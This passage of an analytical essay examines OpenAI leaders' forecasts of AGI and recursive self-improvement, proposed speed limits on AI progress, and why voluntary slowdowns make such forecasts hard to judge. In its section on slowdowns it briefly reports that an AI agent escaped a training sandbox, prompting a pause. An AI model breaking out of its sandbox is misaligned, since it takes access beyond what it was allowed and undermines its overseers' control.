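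Limits can also let unused improvements accumulate. Suppose developers keep the loss of their models at 0.76 for a year while their researchers find improvements at the recent rate of 0.156 a year. When the limit ends, the next model could make the whole year's improvement at once, a slightly larger jump than the one from GPT-4 to the model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. Altman, who in February 2023 preferred an early AGI partly to avoid a stock of unused computing power, now supports a measure that could have a similar effect with algorithms. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too, though they still think a year's delay is probably worthwhile even if progress is faster the year after.

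### "On the eve of the singularity"

In an a16z interview released on 6 December, Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", though in July he had said it was already there. The change may mean only that by December he was thinking of full recursive self-improvement, which had not begun.

He was blunter about the danger than in July. Sanders quotes him as saying that his confidence that OpenAI could "push the button on full RSI" without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high", so he thought there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far" it could go. He described himself as a natural-born accelerationist and found this conclusion hard to accept. His reluctance makes it more believable, though he was also asking for rules that would bind his competitors.

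The November proposal had concerned how capable AI could be. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that Altman now wanted laboratories to agree on how fast AI could improve itself. A speed limit sets an earliest date for reaching a given level of AI. If loss could fall by at most 0.05 a year, for example, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take at least about seventeen months. A limit on capability sets no date, because it lasts until somebody shows that the safeguards are good enough. The arrival of the next level of AI would then depend on safety research, whose pace is even harder to predict.

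Altman had also lost confidence in his own foresight. According to 凤凰网, he thought that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately and that people in 2020 could roughly make out 2025, but he couldn't say with confidence what 2029 would bring. He overrated the forecasters of 2000, few of whom expected smartphones. He expected AI to make inventions such as nanobots and a space elevator possible, but he couldn't predict their order. This doesn't withdraw his forecast of AGI by January 2029, since he could be sure that AGI was coming without knowing what it would lead to.

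### When the date is partly a choice

OpenAI had already slowed down more than once. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", according to Altman and Brockman. Interruptions of a few weeks matter little to a goal set for March 2028, but they show that OpenAI will sometimes stop without an agreement. So far, it has done so only after something has gone wrong.

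A longer slowdown would make OpenAI leaders' forecasts much harder to judge. Suppose a researcher gives recursive self-improvement a 70 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if development continues as it is, and a 20 per cent chance if the laboratories agree on limits. If the researcher thinks such an agreement is 40 per cent likely, the overall chance is 50 per cent. If 2029 begins without recursive self-improvement, the researcher may have been wrong about the technology or right about the agreement. Critics can tell which only if the researcher stated the separate figures beforehand, which Altman, Brockman and Pachocki have not done.

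The forecasts are also harder to judge because the people at OpenAI who make them decide how much compute goes into building AGI. They could miss a date because they kept a promise to slow down, or miss it for another reason and claim afterwards that they had slowed down. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI held back, when and why. The loss figures are a start, since a deliberate pause in pretraining should appear in them as a flat stretch. But a failure to improve would look the same, as OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 show.

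Altman had forecast AGI by the end of 2026, and the a16z interview came out 25 days before then. In the highlights published by 凤凰网, he neither claimed that OpenAI had AGI nor retracted the forecast. He said that working with OpenAI's newest internal models had convinced him that people's intuitions about what AI can't do are mostly wrong. OpenAI's graph also includes an unreleased model that predicts code better than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the company has at least one candidate for the AGI he forecast.
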